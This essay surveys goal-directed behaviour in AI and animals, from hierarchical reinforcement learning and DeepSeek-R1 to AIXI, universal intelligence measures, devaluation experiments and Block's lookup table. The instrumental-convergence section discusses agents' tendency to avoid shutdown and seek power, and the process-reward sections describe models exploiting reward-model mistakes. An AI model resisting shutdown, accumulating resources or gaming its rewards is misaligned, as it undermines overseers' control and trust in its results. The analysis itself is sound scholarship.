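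Other methods learn the options from reward. The option-critic method, which Pierre-Luc Bacon, Jean Harb and Precup published in 2017, adjusts the policies and stopping rules of several options to increase the total reward. Nobody has to name an intermediate goal, but often some options shrink to a single step, or one takes over the whole task. This isn't very surprising, since the reward is the same whether or not the system divides the task sensibly.

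A system can also learn from an attempt how to reach a goal it wasn't pursuing at the time. In hindsight experience replay, which researchers at OpenAI introduced in 2017, a robot arm that pushes a puck to the wrong place stores the attempt as if that place had been the target. It learns from its failures how to reach many different positions, any of which might be useful later. Director, a 2022 system by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, has one part that picks intermediate goals within a learned world model and another that learns to reach them. The first part uses the reward for the whole task, plus a bonus for exploring, to learn which goals to pick.

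### Intermediate goals that serve many ends

Some intermediate goals are useful for almost any purpose. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves, preserve their goals and acquire resources, unless their designers took steps to prevent it. Even a chess-playing robot would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't win games while it is off. Nick Bostrom developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Money, computing power and continued existence help with so many final goals that many different intelligent agents would probably pursue them.

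Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a formal version in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Suppose an agent cares only about where it ends up, and going left leads to one final situation while going right allows a choice between three others. There are 24 ways to assign four different values to the four situations, and in 18 of them the highest value is on the right. So if we know nothing else about the agent's goal, the chance that the best policy goes right is 75%. Turner and colleagues measure power by how well an agent could do on average across many possible goals. If each value is a random number between 0 and 1, the agent can expect 0.5 on the left and 0.75 on the right, where it can pick the best of three.

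Their general theorem assumes that the world is finite and that the agent can fully observe it and follows a best policy. It also requires a symmetry in which the outcomes available in one direction include a relabelled copy of those available in the other. Then, for any assignment of rewards, at least half of the versions obtained by swapping labels favour the direction with more options or are indifferent. A later paper by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli replaced the best policy with a broader class of decision-makers, whose choices change in a suitable way when their goals change.

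The theorem's biggest weakness as a prediction is that people don't choose goals by shuffling labels. Someone who wants a machine to switch itself off will value the outcome with the fewest options most highly. The count also depends on which differences between outcomes matter. If the three situations on the right differ only in the colour of a lamp, the theorem still counts them as three, though hardly any useful goal would depend on that difference.

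Gathering resources also takes time, so an agent with a small task and a deadline may do better to skip it. But I still think a general planner doesn't need a rule telling it to acquire money or computing power if it can work out that they would help, and that it can find this intermediate goal even if nobody listed it.

### Rewarding each step of an argument

The question of intermediate goals takes a new form with language models that reason in writing. A trainer can reward only the final answer, or can also reward each good step towards it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls these outcome rewards and process rewards. Outcome rewards are easy to compute when a program can check the answer, but they don't show which step caused a success or failure. Process rewards do, but a person or a program has to judge every step.

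The best-known early evidence for judging steps comes from Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They collected 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions that a model based on GPT-4 had written for competition-style maths problems. They used these labels to train a process reward model, which estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution. A single bad step can therefore give the whole solution a low score. For comparison, they trained an outcome reward model only on whether solutions reached the right answer.

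For each of 500 test problems, the GPT-4 model generated 1,860 solutions and a reward model picked one. The process model's choice was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the outcome model and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. The process model also beat the outcome model on 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, 72.9% to 63.8%.

The comparison was unfair because the two reward models had learned from different solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which a large process model supplied the labels and all the reward models learned from the same solutions, and step labels again gave better results. The researchers deliberately didn't use reinforcement learning to improve the model that wrote the solutions. Their results therefore show that step labels produce a reward model that is better at judging finished solutions, but not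 whether training a model with that reward model improves its reasoning. Earlier work by Jonathan Uesato and colleagues had found little difference in final performance on primary-school maths.

### DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried the opposite approach on a large scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first model, R1-Zero, which received one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format. DeepSeek gave it no worked examples at this stage and no feedback on which steps were good.

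For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. The training method subtracted the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 were correct and all had the right format, each correct answer scored about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training made everything in the high-scoring answers more likely, including any useless steps, and everything in the low-scoring ones less likely. Over thousands of questions, useful steps appeared more often in correct answers, so their probability rose the most.

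R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of many answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. The model's answers became much longer, and it increasingly checked its work, went back over earlier steps and tried alternatives. It learned these useful intermediate activities without being rewarded for them specifically.

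DeepSeek built R1 to be easier to read and more useful outside maths and programming. It added several stages of training and used thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. After learning from those examples, the model scored only 59.0% on AIME, which DeepSeek attributed partly to the small size of the set. Further reinforcement learning brought the score back up, and the finished R1 reached 79.8%. For general questions, R1 also relied on learned models of what people prefer, so it is a less pure example than R1-Zero.

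DeepSeek had tried process rewards and gave three reasons for dropping them. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. Checking whether a step is correct is also hard, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels are too expensive to collect at scale. And a model in training learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so the trainers have to keep retraining the reward model. DeepSeek acknowledged that these reward models are good at choosing between finished answers, as Lightman and colleagues found, and that its own failure doesn't prove the approach can't work.

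DeepSeek also failed to make a search like AlphaZero's work in training. A chess player chooses among a few dozen legal moves, but a language model can continue a text in vastly more ways. DeepSeek limited the number of continuations, which could leave the search stuck on mediocre solutions, and it couldn't train a model to evaluate half-finished solutions well enough.

R1-Zero could do without intermediate goals largely because its base model was already fairly good at maths. A model that solves 15.6% of a set of equally hard questions has a 93% chance of solving any given one at least once in 16 attempts. The robot with four actions and a goal 20 steps away would succeed about once in $10^{12}$ random attempts, and until then it would learn nothing from a reward for the final goal. DeepSeek had trained its base model on a large amount of maths and code, including web pages with answers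 written by OpenAI's models. When DeepSeek first tried the same training on smaller models, they didn't improve meaningfully on the AIME.

But borrowed reasoning can't be the whole explanation. DeepSeek also trained a small maths model that had been released in August 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. After this training, it scored 22.3% on the AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary version.

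### Making step rewards depend on the answer

Researchers still disagreed in 2026 about which kind of reward is easier to exploit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says process rewards are harder to exploit and presents them as a direct application of Ng and colleagues' theorem. *VeriGate* (2026) argues that a trustworthy answer-checking program is difficult to fool, whereas a process reward model is learned and can be biased and exploited. DeepSeek's experience supports *VeriGate*'s argument.

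The theorem doesn't cover process rewards in general, but it would apply if trainers turned the step scores into potentials, as the *Guide* suggests, and added only the differences between them. The usual process reward, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines it, adds up the scores of all the steps. Suppose a correct answer is worth 10 points and each valid-looking step is worth 1. A correct solution with five steps earns 15, and a wrong one with 20 valid-looking steps earns 20. The model is rewarded for adding steps, just as the cyclist was rewarded for riding in circles. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that step rewards can produce overly long or unnecessary reasoning unless something constrains the solution as a whole.

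Using potentials removes the incentive, but it can also make the bonuses useless. The bonuses for a whole solution always add up to the same amount, so they don't change what is learned by a method like DeepSeek's, which compares total rewards for answers to the same question. Potentials can help only if the method assigns credit to individual steps.

The best case for step rewards in 2026 comes from work that makes them depend on the final answer. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that raw step scores can reward fluent but wrong solutions. Its method, PROGRS, corrects for a reward model that overrates wrong solutions as a group. If three wrong solutions had step scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, subtracting their average would leave 0.1, 0 and −0.1. The scores can still show which wrong solution was more promising, but on average they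 no longer reward wrong solutions. PROGRS also gives less weight to unstable scores. It consistently improved accuracy on several maths benchmarks, and further tests indicated that these corrections were responsible, since simply adding step rewards didn't have the same effect. The method still needs a program that can check the final answers.

Step scores can also help after training, when the model can no longer learn to exploit them. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) uses them to find the weakest step in a solution, and the model then rewrites everything from that point. One of the scoring methods it compares has a model finish each partial solution eight times and bases the score on how often the final answer is correct, so nobody has to decide in advance what a good step looks like.

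## Can intelligence be defined for all goals and environments at once?

The systems described so far each pursued one goal or a family of similar goals. A general definition of intelligence would also have to cover goals and environments that nobody has thought of yet. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to write such a definition as a single equation, building on Hutter's earlier theory of an ideal agent. They collected informal definitions from psychologists and AI researchers, including McCarthy, and condensed them into the statement that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

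### One score for all environments

In their framework, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward at each step, and the agent responds with an action that can depend on everything that has happened so far. Legg and Hutter couldn't assume that every agent understands language, so the reward has to convey the goal, much as treats do when someone trains a dog. If an environment gives a reward only for checkmate, checkmate is the goal. Other environments can reward other things, so a range of environments also covers a range of goals.

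The agent's score is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi.$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, or more exactly its policy.
- $\mu$ is an environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed computer, called the reference machine.
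- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because they regard Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, as part of intelligence. Nearly everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces 2, 4, 6, 8, but its next term is 58, which would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

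A toy version has only three environments. In the first, pressing "left" always gives a reward. In the second, the agent has to alternate between left and right. The third is chess. One agent is a simple learner that remembers its last few moves and the rewards that followed, and the other is a perfect chess program that can do nothing else. The program lengths for the environments are invented, and the one for chess is much too short.

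| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Learner's reward | Chess program's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press left | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Alternate | 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Chess | 12 bits | 0.00024 | 0 | 1 |
| **Weighted total** | | | **0.1375** | **0.00024** |

The learner scores more than 500 times as much as the chess program. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below an agent that just keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward came next. So an agent whose search works in only one environment can rank below one that doesn't search but fills in a table from experience.

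Looking ahead still helps, as in another of their examples, where an agent is at the bottom of a playground slide and the available reward halves every turn. Resting earns a sixteenth of that turn's full reward. Climbing earns nothing, but sliding down on the next turn earns that turn's full reward. An agent that considers only the next reward will rest, while one that considers the next two can work out that climbing and then sliding earns more than five times as much as resting twice.

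### AIXI

Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, gets the highest possible score. At every turn, it considers all the computable environments that fit what has happened so far. It gives more weight to environments that are simpler or that make this history more probable. It then uses these weights to calculate the expected reward of every possible plan, and takes the first action of the best one.

Suppose pressing "left" has earned a reward three times in a row. One hypothesis is that left always earns a reward, which takes 3 bits to describe. Another is that left earns a reward three times and then right does, which takes, say, 9 bits. Both fit the history, but the first has 64 times the weight, so AIXI would press left again. If that earned no reward, it would drop the first hypothesis and try right.

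AIXI is the extreme case of a goal-directed process. It uses every possible world model and searches every possible outcome, whereas MuZero learns one world model and searches a small part of what might happen. AIXI also needs no prior knowledge of the subject.

It is also impossible to build, because no program can compute $K$. If one could, a second program could use it to go through all strings of digits in order and print the first one whose complexity is over a million bits. This second program, even with the first one inside it, would presumably be much shorter than a million bits. Since it prints the string, the string's complexity would also be below a million bits, which is a contradiction. (If the first program is very long, a larger number than a million gives the same contradiction.) Legg and Hutter add that even if $K$ were computable, working out all the expected rewards would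 be hopeless in practice.

Like the agent, the score cannot be computed exactly. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) turns it into a practical test by using randomly generated programs as environments, but the test can only estimate the score from a finite sample.

### What counts as simple?

The reference machine is in effect a choice of programming language. Switching languages changes $K$ by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between them. A difference of 20 bits matters little when measuring the complexity of a long file, but in Legg and Hutter's sum it can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

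Suppose the reference machine in the toy example has chess built in, so that chess takes 1 bit to describe, pressing left takes 6 and alternating takes 8. The chess program now scores 0.5 and the learner about 0.017, which reverses their ranking even though neither agent has changed.

Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for any computable policy, such as "always do nothing", there is a reference machine that gives a very large weight to one particular trap. As long as the agent follows the policy, the trap behaves exactly as AIXI would otherwise expect the world to behave. Once the agent deviates, the trap gives zero reward forever.

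Suppose AIXI starts out about 99% sure that it is in the trap, and rewards are scaled so that the most it can earn is 1. Deviating is then worth at most about 0.01, because it can earn reward only in the remaining 1% of cases. So AIXI obeys the policy as long as it expects to earn more than 0.01 by obeying. Obeying never gives it evidence against the trap, so its belief stays at about 99%. If the policy correctly predicts every third digit in a series of zeros and ones and gets the rest wrong, AIXI will do the same and be right only a third of the time, less often than if it guessed at random.

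So an AIXI built with one reference machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when measured with another. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, can also score arbitrarily close to the maximum with the right choice of machine. Hutter had earlier proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. The 2015 paper shows that every agent is Pareto optimal, because for any agent, some environment rewards what it does and punishes everything else.

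Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the machine could change the ranking, but they expected the effect to be small for capable agents and simple machines. The later result doesn't refute this. Leike and Hutter call their own machines unnatural, and they don't show that switching between two ordinary programming languages would make much difference. But nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Requiring a short translation to and from some standard machine only moves the problem to the choice of the standard. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, and I think that is right. The equation gives sensible answers once people agree on what counts as simple, but it doesn't determine what should count as simple.

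An agent that explores more might depend less on the choice of reference machine. AIXI gets stuck because it explores too little. An agent called BayesExp explores on purpose, and its average performance eventually approaches the best possible with any reference machine. But to do this, it has to try actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

### A table can score almost as well as AIXI

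The score depends only on what an agent does. Leike and Hutter use a lookup table to prove that computable agents can get as close as you like to AIXI's score. In their version, later rewards count for less. If each turn counts 10% less than the one before, the first 44 turns carry 99% of the total weight, so a table of AIXI's actions for those turns loses at most 1% of the maximum reward. With ten possible combinations of observation and reward at each turn, the table needs about $10^{43}$ rows. A table with the right entries exists, although no general method could work out AIXI's actions to fill it in.

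Legg and Hutter anticipated this issue, which Block's giant table of conversations also raises. They don't care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, as long as it succeeds in a huge range of environments. They also keep efficiency out of the definition. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person because its brain was smaller. Their equation therefore doesn't support the view that intelligence lies in the process, because they deliberately left the process out of it.

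### The No Free Lunch theorem

Some critics think a universal measure of intelligence is impossible for a different reason, the No Free Lunch theorem for search and optimisation. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that every method that never checks the same option twice does equally well when averaged over all possible problems.

Suppose each of three boxes either contains a prize or is empty, which gives eight possible arrangements. Someone who opens the left box and then the middle one finds at least one prize in six of the eight, and so does someone who opens the right box and then the middle one. Choosing the second box based on what was in the first doesn't help, because whatever someone has seen so far, each unopened box contains a prize in exactly half of the arrangements still possible.

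Now suppose the right box never has a prize unless the left one does too. That rules out two arrangements. Of the remaining six, the person who starts on the left succeeds in five and the person who starts on the right in four, so this one restriction is enough to make one method better than the other.

The theorem therefore applies only when all problems count equally or, more exactly, when shuffling the boxes doesn't change a problem's weight. Equal weights are a strange assumption, because almost all possible problems have no pattern. A row of 100 boxes has $2^{100}$ arrangements, and fewer than one in a thousand of them have a description shorter than 90 bits. An average over all the arrangements is mostly an average over ones with no pattern to learn.

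Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure because they don't use equal weights. That is correct, but their measure can then rank methods only because of the weights. Under the theorem, no method is better than another without an assumption about which problems matter, and the reference machine supplies that assumption by setting the weights.

### LeCun and Hassabis

The theorem came up again in December 2025, in a public argument between two leading AI researchers. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, said on a podcast that general intelligence was "complete BS". He argued that people are highly specialised and seem general to themselves only because they can't imagine the problems they are unable to solve. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) quotes him as saying that "we're general in all of the problems that we can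 imagine". His example was chess, which people are bad at because they lack the memory to explore many lines of play.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he accepted that the No Free Lunch theorem means, in practice, that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it is learning. But he argued that brains and today's large AI models are approximate Turing machines, and that such systems could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess.

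Both overstate their case. No computer program can learn to predict everything computable. For any program, a computer can generate a series of zeros and ones that the program always gets wrong, by running the program and reversing each prediction. If brains are approximately Turing machines, the same argument applies to them. But nobody needs to predict that series, and nobody needs the countless patternless functions that LeCun would have to include among the problems we can't solve. It is more useful to ask how wide a range of structured problems a system can learn to solve, and people can learn to solve a much wider range than a calculator or Deep Blue can.

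LeCun also said that intelligence comes down to predicting the consequences of actions and using those predictions to plan. This is close to the definition of a goal-directed process with a world model. He objected to the word "general", but not to the idea that intelligence consists in finding means to ends.

### The case for specialisation

Two months later, LeCun and three colleagues developed his argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and that none of the popular ones meets all three criteria. They say definitions based on what people can do aren't general, because human abilities aren't general either. In their view, Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player in history, is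 good at chess only by human standards. They consider definitions that cover everything computable, including Legg and Hutter's, infeasible because if a system divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each one approaches zero.

That argument doesn't work against Legg and Hutter. The weights in their sum add up to at most 1, so some finite set of environments carries 99% of the total. An agent could concentrate on those and ignore the rest. The set may be far too large for any real machine, but showing this takes a separate argument. Goldfeder and colleagues argue more convincingly that many kinds of planning are intractable in the worst case, and that a system can avoid those cases by limiting its environments and goals. The results on universal plans support this, and so does Goldfeder and colleagues' complaint that no one can measure the score properly, which Legg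 and Hutter admit.

They propose that the field aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to outperform people at anything people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure success by how quickly the system learns. They expect specialized systems to outperform general ones, so they think different AIs should handle tasks as different as predicting how proteins fold and folding laundry.

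AlphaZero suggests that this depends partly on what we count as the system. Its learning method was fairly general, but the separate network for each game was a specialist. Goldfeder and colleagues don't object to general methods, and they accept Sutton's "Bitter Lesson". But specialists don't always do better. At the Mathematical Olympiad, general-purpose language models did better in 2025 than AlphaProof, a specialist in formal proofs, did in 2024, though on different problems.

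The new definition also has to specify which tasks matter. Of the tasks humans can't do, Goldfeder and colleagues count only the useful ones, but they leave it to others to define "useful". Defining it is another way of choosing the weights. A system that could learn to outperform people at everything they do would satisfy most people who talk about AGI, whatever they called it.

### Skill and efficiency

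The emphasis on learning comes largely from François Chollet, whose 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* argues that skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence. A developer can give a system any level of skill at a given task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data. A high score may then reflect the developer's effort more than the system's intelligence.

Chollet instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. This definition takes into account the system's priors (what was built in at the start), its experience, and how different the new situations are from those it has already met. If two systems end up equally good at the same tasks, the one that started with less built in and needed less practice counts as more intelligent.

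AlphaZero played 44 million practice games of chess, about 400 times as many as a grandmaster would play at ten a day for thirty years. AlphaZero plays better, but it learns much less from each game. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a grandmaster starts with a brain that evolution has shaped over millions of years, and it is hard to say how much that helps. Chollet's solution is to fix the priors, meaning what the solver knows at the start. His visual puzzles, called ARC, assume only basic knowledge such as counting and recognising objects. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver has to work out from a few examples.

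This definition handles tables much better than Legg and Hutter's. A table filled in by hand may perform perfectly, but all its skill was there at the start, and it learns nothing from experience. Legg and Hutter's score does reward fast learning, because an agent that learns slowly misses early rewards. But an agent that already knows the answers scores even higher, with no penalty for its prior knowledge.

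Chollet's definition still involves arbitrary choices. Someone has to select the range of tasks, and his formal version also measures complexity by program length, so it too is uncomputable and depends on a reference machine. Goldfeder and colleagues say their proposal is closest to his, but they reject his use of the word "general" and his view that researchers should measure progress against human intelligence. Chollet himself calls people general only in a limited sense.

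### Can a reward express every goal?

Legg and Hutter assume that a stream of numbers can convey any goal. In "Reward is enough" (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton made the bolder claim that maximising reward could be enough to produce most of the abilities we associate with intelligence. A squirrel that maximises a reward for avoiding hunger needs to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and allow for the seasons. Nobody has to specify those abilities separately, just as R1-Zero learned to check its work without being told to.

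Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in "Scalar reward is not enough" (2022) that a single number is a poor way to represent several conflicting goals. They prefer to give the system a separate reward for each goal, so that people can see the trade-offs and change their priorities without retraining it from scratch.

Suppose a plane can make one flight before winter. It can take ten crates of medicine to either of two villages or, because visiting both uses more fuel, four to each. Someone who doesn't want to leave either village without medicine will choose four each. But no fixed reward per crate leads to that choice. If a crate is worth the same in both villages, say 1, four each earns 8 and ten to one village earns 10. If a crate is worth more in one village, taking ten there still earns more than taking four to each.

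A designer can fix this by giving one reward at the end, such as 1 point if both villages have received at least four crates. A single number can therefore express this goal, but not as a sum of values for each crate. The designer still has to know the right compromise in advance, so Vamplew and colleagues' argument is more persuasive about practice than about principle.

David Abel and colleagues found a stricter limit in "On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" (2021). They proved that some tasks can't be expressed using rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. One such task is "always go in the same direction", where any direction will do.

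Suppose a robot alternates between two situations, X and Y, whatever it does, and chooses left or right in each. We want it to go left in both or right in both. Let $x_L$ and $x_R$ be the rewards for left and right at X, and $y_L$ and $y_R$ the rewards at Y. The two policies we want earn $x_L + y_L$ and $x_R + y_R$, and the two we don't want earn $x_L + y_R$ and $x_R + y_L$. Both pairs add up to the same total, so no choice of rewards can make both policies we want earn more than both of the ones we don't.

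The problem disappears if the situation includes a record of the robot's first choice, because the reward can then depend on whether the second choice matches it. Ng and colleagues kept a similar record of the flags their learner had collected. In Legg and Hutter's environments, rewards can depend on the whole history, so Abel's counterexample doesn't affect their measure.

Some goals still can't be expressed as maximising expected reward, even with a full record. A hospital might want a delivery robot to be as fast as possible while keeping the chance of a collision below one in a thousand. An agent that maximises expected reward gives each collision a fixed penalty. If the penalty is low, the robot will exceed the risk limit when the gain in speed is large enough. If it is high, the robot will slow down to reduce a risk that was already acceptable. An engineer can often find a penalty that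 works for one building, but it may be wrong for the next one, where the corridors are longer or more crowded.

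## How can one tell goal-directed behaviour from fixed rules?

A measure that counts only results gives a good enough table of if-then rules the same score as a planner, so an observer needs a different test to tell which is producing the behaviour. William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890, reprinted 1918), proposed looking for a fixed end that a creature reaches by varying means.

James compared iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. If a card covers the magnet's poles, the filings press against it forever and never go round the edge, whereas Romeo will climb a wall or find another way to reach Juliet. With the lover, James wrote, it is "the end which is fixed, the path may be modified indefinitely". He drew the same contrast between air bubbles and a frog under an upturned jar of water. The bubbles rise and stay at the top, while the frog bumps into the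 glass, explores and dives again until it comes out under the rim.

A headless frog is a harder case. If an experimenter puts acid on its right knee, the right foot wipes it off. If the experimenter has amputated that foot, the left one often wipes off the acid instead. Two nineteenth-century physiologists, Pflüger and Lewes, argued that a mere mechanism couldn't do this, just as the right trigger of a shotgun doesn't fire the left barrel when the right one is empty. But two rules would be enough: "wipe with the nearer foot" and "if the irritation continues, use the other". James conceded a chapter later that blinking at a cinder suits its purpose as well as running for a train does, so an outside observer might not be able to tell a reflex from a voluntary act.

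One detour is therefore weak evidence of goal-directed behaviour. A list of rules can handle any obstacle that somebody, or evolution, has prepared it for, so the test is more informative when the obstacle is new.

### The wasp story

A digger wasp became the standard example of a creature that fails James's test. The wasp paralyses a cricket as food for her young and leaves it at the entrance to her burrow. She goes inside to check the burrow, then comes out and drags the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and checks the burrow again. In the popular version, one wasp did this forty times. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such mindless routines, after the wasp genus *Sphex*, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett cited the story repeatedly over thirty years.

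Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the story of the Sphex wasp to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879. Fabre found that the wasps in one colony kept checking the burrow for as long as he kept moving the cricket, but those in another dragged it straight in after he had moved it a few times. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham then tested a single wasp on several days, and she stopped checking after roughly four to seven repetitions. Dennett and Hofstadter made the story famous by quoting a version by the engineer Dean Wooldridge. He apparently took it from a work that described the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph, but he left that result out.

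Jane Brockmann published the most systematic test in 1985. She moved the prey of 31 wasps to 15 different positions. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all 15 times, ten broke out of the loop, five gave up looking for their prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons.

Even the wasps that kept checking may have had a good reason. Brockmann thought the routine protected them against prey getting stuck in the burrow. Walter Teschner noticed that some digger wasps use the trip inside to turn round, which puts them in position to pull the prey in. Wasps of a related species look after several nests at once and adjust how many caterpillars they bring to each according to what they found when they inspected it.

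A wasp that breaks the loop doesn't necessarily have a goal either, since it could be following another rule, such as "skip the check after five in a row". Keijzer concludes that the wasps' behaviour is neither completely fixed nor completely variable, and that the story has lasted because people find it striking.

### Spoiling the reward

James's test changes the obstacles but keeps the goal the same. In 1981 the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson instead made the goal less desirable and watched whether their rats kept pursuing it.

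Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food, and also received another kind that arrived whether they pressed or not. The researchers then gave the rats one of the two foods without the lever, followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats feel sick. The experimental group got the food they had worked for, and the control group got the free food. When the rats could later press the lever again, with no food delivered, the experimental group pressed less than the control group.

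In a 1982 study, Adams varied how much training rats received. Some earned a sugar pellet for each of 100 presses, and others for each of 500. He paired the pellets with sickness for only some of the rats in each group.

| Study | Training | Food that the researchers spoiled | Pressing in the test without food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | One earned food, one free food | Earned food | Lower than in the control group |
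| 1981 | One earned food, one free food | Free food | Control group |
| 1982 | 100 rewarded presses | Earned food | Lower than in rats whose food was unspoiled |
| 1982 | 500 rewarded presses | Earned food | About the same as in rats whose food was unspoiled |

Withholding the food is essential because, if pressing still produced pellets, the rats could learn from each unpleasant mouthful to stop. Without pellets, they have to combine two things they learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food makes them sick. A rat that does so is choosing an action by its expected effect. A rule such as "in this box, press the lever" doesn't include the food, so spoiling the food doesn't change the rule. Psychologists therefore interpret a drop in pressing as a sign of a goal, and persistence as a sign of a habit. The control group rules out the possibility that sickness just makes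 rats less active. Researchers also need to check that the rats really dislike the spoiled food, because rats that still liked it would have good reason to keep pressing.

A numerical example from reinforcement learning shows the same difference. Suppose one program stores a value of 10 for pressing the lever, and another stores the facts that pressing brings a pellet and that a pellet is worth 10. If the pellet's value drops to −5, the second program immediately calculates that pressing is worth −5. The first program keeps its value of 10 until it presses the lever and gets a pellet.

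A table of rules could also pass this test if it had a row for food that now causes sickness. But the rats had never had the chance to press the lever in that condition, so trial and error couldn't have filled in that row. This makes devaluation a better test than moving the wasp's cricket, because the wasp can learn a new response from the repetitions.

Long training doesn't always produce habits. Kosaki and Dickinson reported in 2010 that rats trained for a long time with two actions and two different rewards still responded to devaluation. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to create habits in people, including through overtraining. The 1982 result shows that an animal can begin with a goal and end with something like a per-case rule, but whether this happens doesn't depend only on the number of repetitions.

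### Goals as good predictions

To decide what has a goal, Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting a system's behaviour. The physical stance uses the laws of physics, and the design stance uses knowledge of what the system is supposed to do. The intentional stance means treating the system as a rational agent and predicting that it will do whatever makes sense given its beliefs and desires. Nobody can follow a chess computer's circuits during a game, but a strong player can look for the best move and expect the computer to make it. For Dennett, a system really has beliefs and desires if one can reliably predict its behaviour this way across many circumstances.

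Sutton used this idea to fill a gap in McCarthy's definition of intelligence, which doesn't explain how to tell whether something has a goal. Matuschak's *Rich Sutton* summarises Sutton's 2016 proposal that a goal-seeking system is one we understand more usefully through its outcomes than through its mechanisms. The people in a house can best predict their thermostat by assuming it is trying to keep the rooms at a certain temperature, while an engineer repairing it is better off thinking about switches and wires.

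This seems to make goals depend on the observer's convenience, but Dennett argued that they describe a pattern that is real whether or not anyone needs it to make a prediction. He imagined Martians who can calculate the movement of every particle on Earth. They could predict exactly how a stockbroker will move his fingers as he orders some shares. But without the intentional stance, they would miss the fact that countless other movements would have placed the same order. This is the pattern James described, in which the end is fixed and the means vary.

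By Sutton's definition, even a driver who only follows the table for the four-junction town has a goal while the roads are open, because a passenger who knows the destination can predict every turn. People who reject that conclusion usually believe that the process matters as well as the behaviour.

### Block's table

Ned Block gave the best-known argument for that belief in his 1981 paper "Psychologism and Behaviorism". He imagined a machine that has to hold a typed conversation for a fixed time, such as an hour, which makes the number of possible conversations finite. Programmers list every conversation in which the machine's side is sensible.

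When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the judge answers, the machine looks for a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. Its replies are as good as the programmers could make them. Changing the goal halfway through doesn't reveal that the machine is using a list, because the list includes conversations in which the judge does that. James's obstacles and Adams's spoiled food would be more entries in the list if someone turned them into questions.

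Block thought that this machine had no more intelligence than a toaster, and that all the intelligence in its replies belonged to the programmers. He concluded that behaviour alone can't settle whether a system is intelligent, even if we include everything it would have said in other conversations. Intelligence also depends on how the system produces its replies.

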